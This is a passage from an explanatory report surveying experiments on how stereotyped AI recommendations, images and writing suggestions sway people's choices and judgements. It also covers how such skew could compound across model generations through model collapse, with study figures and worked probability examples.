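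Participants also lost nothing by following the advice, because the four suitable candidates were equally good. The experiment therefore shows that a biased recommendation can sway a choice between closely matched candidates, but not that people would pass over a clearly better one. The participants were not making real hires, and the session lasted about 25 minutes. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether participants' views of the groups had changed by the end.

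Even so, the result is a problem for companies that rely on a person to catch a system's bias, because participants who called the recommendations poor were still swayed by them. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring human review fall short for this reason.

Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand may slightly reduce stereotyped choices. In an *implicit association test*, people sort words or pictures into paired categories, and faster sorting suggests a stronger mental link between the categories in a pair. Participants who took one before the résumé task chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. This is only a promising trend, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall but none of the individual comparisons were significant.

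### Accepting what the model offers

Advice can also affect how people describe strangers. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of young White men and women and picked traits that fitted their first impressions. In a session of about 20 minutes, they did this for 24 faces without suggestions and then for 24 new faces with them. The suggestions were single words in two of the experiments and short descriptions by GPT-3.5 in the other two. The researchers had told GPT-3.5 to include particular traits in its descriptions.

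Participants chose somewhat stereotyped traits even without suggestions. Stereotyped suggestions strengthened this tendency, and suggestions that reversed the stereotypes reversed it. In the first three experiments, the gender difference in participants' choices was 37% to 51% as large as the difference in the stereotyped suggestions, but only 21% to 45% as large as the difference in the reversed ones. Participants were especially reluctant to accept stereotypically feminine traits for men. Neutral descriptions removed participants' own stereotyping in one experiment but not in the next, where GPT-3.5 could word the descriptions more freely.

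Participants could still see the suggestions while they chose, so this study also measured choices made with help from the suggestions. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because Allan and colleagues deliberately made the suggestions as stereotyped as they could.

In five experiments with 2,994 American adults, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, found that people were more likely to choose a stereotyped AI-generated picture when more of the options were stereotyped. This is partly because they had fewer alternatives, since a user whose four options all show male surgeons can only pick a man. Telling people about the stereotypes led them to avoid those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless. A user might therefore reject a picture that links a racial group with crime but still accept one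 that shows a nurse as a woman.

### Do stereotyped pictures change what people think?

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. The 100 participants first looked at sets of six photographs, showing a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group saw abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the task.

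The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32% to 38% after participants saw the generated pictures and fell from 28% to 27% after they saw the patterns. The two changes differ by about 7 points, with a margin of error from 1 to 13. Participants answered right after seeing the pictures, so the experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasts. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since the pictures and the question were about the same job.

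A larger set of experiments found no such increase. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 833, 523 and 525 participants. In sessions of about 15 minutes, participants tried out what they believed was a new image generator and viewed four pictures for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and receptionist. They then took an implicit association test of how strongly they linked men with brilliance, on which a score of 0 means no link in either direction.

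| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All stereotyped | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| Three in four stereotyped | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| All against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the link, although the study was too small to rule out a slight increase. Pictures that went against the stereotype halved the score in the first study. The drop was smaller in the second study, where it was significant only when compared with a group that saw no pictures, and it disappeared in the third. The average drop across the three studies was a little over a third of the drop in the first.

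The two sets of results are compatible. Glickman and Sharot asked about the job shown in the pictures, whereas Sim and colleagues measured a broader association, between men and genius, that people had been forming all their lives. Fifteen minutes of pictures may change people's guesses about financial managers without changing that association.

Longer exposure might have a larger effect. Sim and colleagues found that more frequent users of image generators scored higher on questionnaires about sexism, but this correlation can't show which came first. *Online images speak louder than words when it comes to gender stereotypes* (Stanford University, 2024) reports that people who searched for pictures of occupations showed more gender bias than those who searched for text, and that an effect was still visible three days later. Those pictures came from the web rather than a generator, but the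 result gives some reason to expect lasting effects from generated images too.

People don't necessarily want the pictures that might reduce their bias. In the third study by Sim and colleagues, 44% of participants preferred generated pictures that match the real workforce, 32% preferred equal numbers of women and men, and only 4% preferred pictures that go against the stereotype.

#### Does it help to know that a machine made it?

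In one experiment, telling people that some statements were AI-generated did not significantly change how far they agreed with the statements. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate their agreement with statements about men and women. Half came from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and half were well-established facts written by people. The warning did not identify which statements were AI-generated. The experiment tested only the effect of this warning, so it doesn't show whether reading the statements changed anyone's mind.

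In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, labeling an answer as AI made people much more likely to adopt it, the opposite of a warning's intended effect. Participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw another answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, participants switched 33% of the time if the other answer came from an AI system and 11% of the time if it came from a person. When the researchers swapped the labels, participants switched 32% of the time for a person's answers labeled as AI and 17% of the time for an AI system's answers labeled as human. People seem to have assumed that the AI system was better at the task. They would have less reason to assume this if it claimed that men hide their feelings.

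### Do people's stories and essays become more alike?

Conventional output can also affect what people write. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories were more similar to one another.

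The loss may be greater for some groups than for others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about culturally specific subjects, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. Models show a similar bias when they default to American law in their answers, but here the bias appears in text written under the name of a person in India.

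Writing with a language model can make people's essays more alike, depending on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) compared essays that people wrote with GPT-3, a base model, and with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The similarity came mainly from the model's text, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This fits the evidence that post-training makes a model's output much less varied. It also suggests that the writers were accepting conventional sentences rather than learning to think more conventionally.

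### How a skew could feed on itself

Outputs may also affect later models. A model produces skewed text or pictures, people publish some of them, and a developer trains the next model on web pages that include them. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety over several rounds *model collapse*. It differs from mode collapse, which can happen to a single model during post-training.

Suppose a model has learned from 100 pictures of nurses, 2 of which show a man in a headscarf. It produces 100 new pictures with the same probabilities, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new pictures shows a man in a headscarf is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If none does, no later model in the chain can produce such a picture, because none will have been trained on one. The chance that these pictures have disappeared is just over half after five rounds and about 70% after ten.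 Rare cases can disappear this way by chance alone, even though nothing in this example favors the typical nurse.

The outcome is different if developers add the new pictures to the old ones, because the two original pictures of men in headscarves stay in the collection for good. Even if the first 100 generated pictures include no such men, the two originals still make up 1% of the next model's training pictures. For that share to fall to 0.2%, nine rounds in a row would have to produce none, which has about a 1 in 300 chance of happening.

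Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the general theory for data that follow a bell curve. If each round replaces the data, the variance (a measure of spread) shrinks to zero. If each round adds n new samples to everything collected so far, the expected share of the original variance that remains in the long run is:

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

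With 10 samples per round, about 84% of the variance remains, and with 100 samples, about 98% does. Real training sets have millions of examples, so chance alone should remove little of their variety as long as the human material stays in the training set.

#### When adding is not enough

That reassuring result assumes that each model's outputs are a fair sample of what it has learned. Qiao and colleagues prove that variety can disappear even when the original data remain, if each round keeps only the generated samples closest to some ideal. The kept samples cluster together, and the original data become a shrinking share of the total. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, including a fixed ideal, so it is better evidence that variety declines than of how fast it declines.

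Qiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions such as hospitals, which may filter generated data by comparing it with their own unrepresentative records. They propose building a shared standard of comparison from several institutions' data without exchanging the raw records. Similar filtering could happen on the web, where users publish the pictures they like best and may choose the most conventional ones.

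Sampling settings could have a similar effect. Suppose 15% of the nurses in the human material are men, and every model squares the odds it has learned, as a temperature of 0.5 does for a choice between two words. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, the share of men falls from 15% to 3%, and then to 0.1%. If human material always makes up half of the training data, the share of men among nurses in that data stops falling at about 8%. But the models still square the odds when they produce pictures, so fewer than 1% of the nurses they draw are men.

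### Passing pictures and descriptions between models

Skew can also move between finished models without further training. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (January 2026), Dogan, Weiss and colleagues gave photographs of people to LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images, and asked it to describe the person's activity or emotion in 50 to 60 words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 then made a new picture from each description. The table shows the share of women in the original and new pictures. For the wider scenes, it leaves out cases where the gender was unclear.

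| Photographs of | Original | New |
|---|---|---|
| Happy people, faces only | 59% | 92% |
| Happy people, wider scenes | 50% | 77% |
| Angry people, wider scenes | 14% | 57% |
| People dancing or making music | 23% | 66% |
| People doing sports | 9% | 20% |

People also became younger. Among the close-up pictures of happy faces, the share of people who looked Asian fell from 16% to under 1%.

Some of these changes fit stereotypes, but the one for sports goes against the association of sports with men. A simpler explanation is that the descriptions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so the image model filled them in with its defaults, as it would for an underspecified prompt, even though the original photographs showed these details. Weinmann and colleagues found that several image generators default to a woman when prompted for "a person".

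Part of the shift may come from a difference in labeling, because LLaVA-NeXT labeled the new pictures while the original labels came with the datasets. The main experiment turned each photograph into a description and back into a picture only once. Repeating the process in a smaller test changed little further, so these results show no sign that the bias keeps growing.

People can produce a similar drift by themselves. In the *Many mickles make a muckle* experiments, participants passed descriptions of women and men along a chain from memory. The descriptions began with no gender difference, but after four people they were full of traditional stereotypes. Here too, people may have replaced lost details with what seemed typical.

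In the experiment with happy and sad faces, Glickman and Sharot found that people called the groups "more sad" slightly over half the time. An image classifier trained on their answers did so 65% of the time, and new participants who saw its answers gradually became more likely to answer "more sad" too. The bias did not grow when people learned from other people's answers instead, so a chain of people doesn't always add bias. The experiment shows bias passing from people to a machine and back, though the machine classified images rather than generating them.

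### Has the loop appeared in deployed systems?

None of these experiments observed the whole loop in a system the public uses. Qiao and colleagues studied repeated training in theory and in controlled tests, and Dogan and colleagues never retrained their models. To observe the loop in a public system, researchers would need to know how much generated material entered each new model's training data and what the model would have produced without it. Companies seldom release enough information to work that out.

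Comparisons between model generations can't settle the question either. Over four generations of Stable Diffusion, the share of men in the pictures rose and then fell below where it started, which doesn't fit a steadily growing bias. But the developers changed many other things between versions, and some of those changes could have reduced bias enough to hide a feedback effect.

Developers already routinely and deliberately train new models on older models' answers. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety while learning from two other models' answers. Training on examples from only two human writers might have narrowed it too, so this case doesn't show that machine-written text is harmful in itself.
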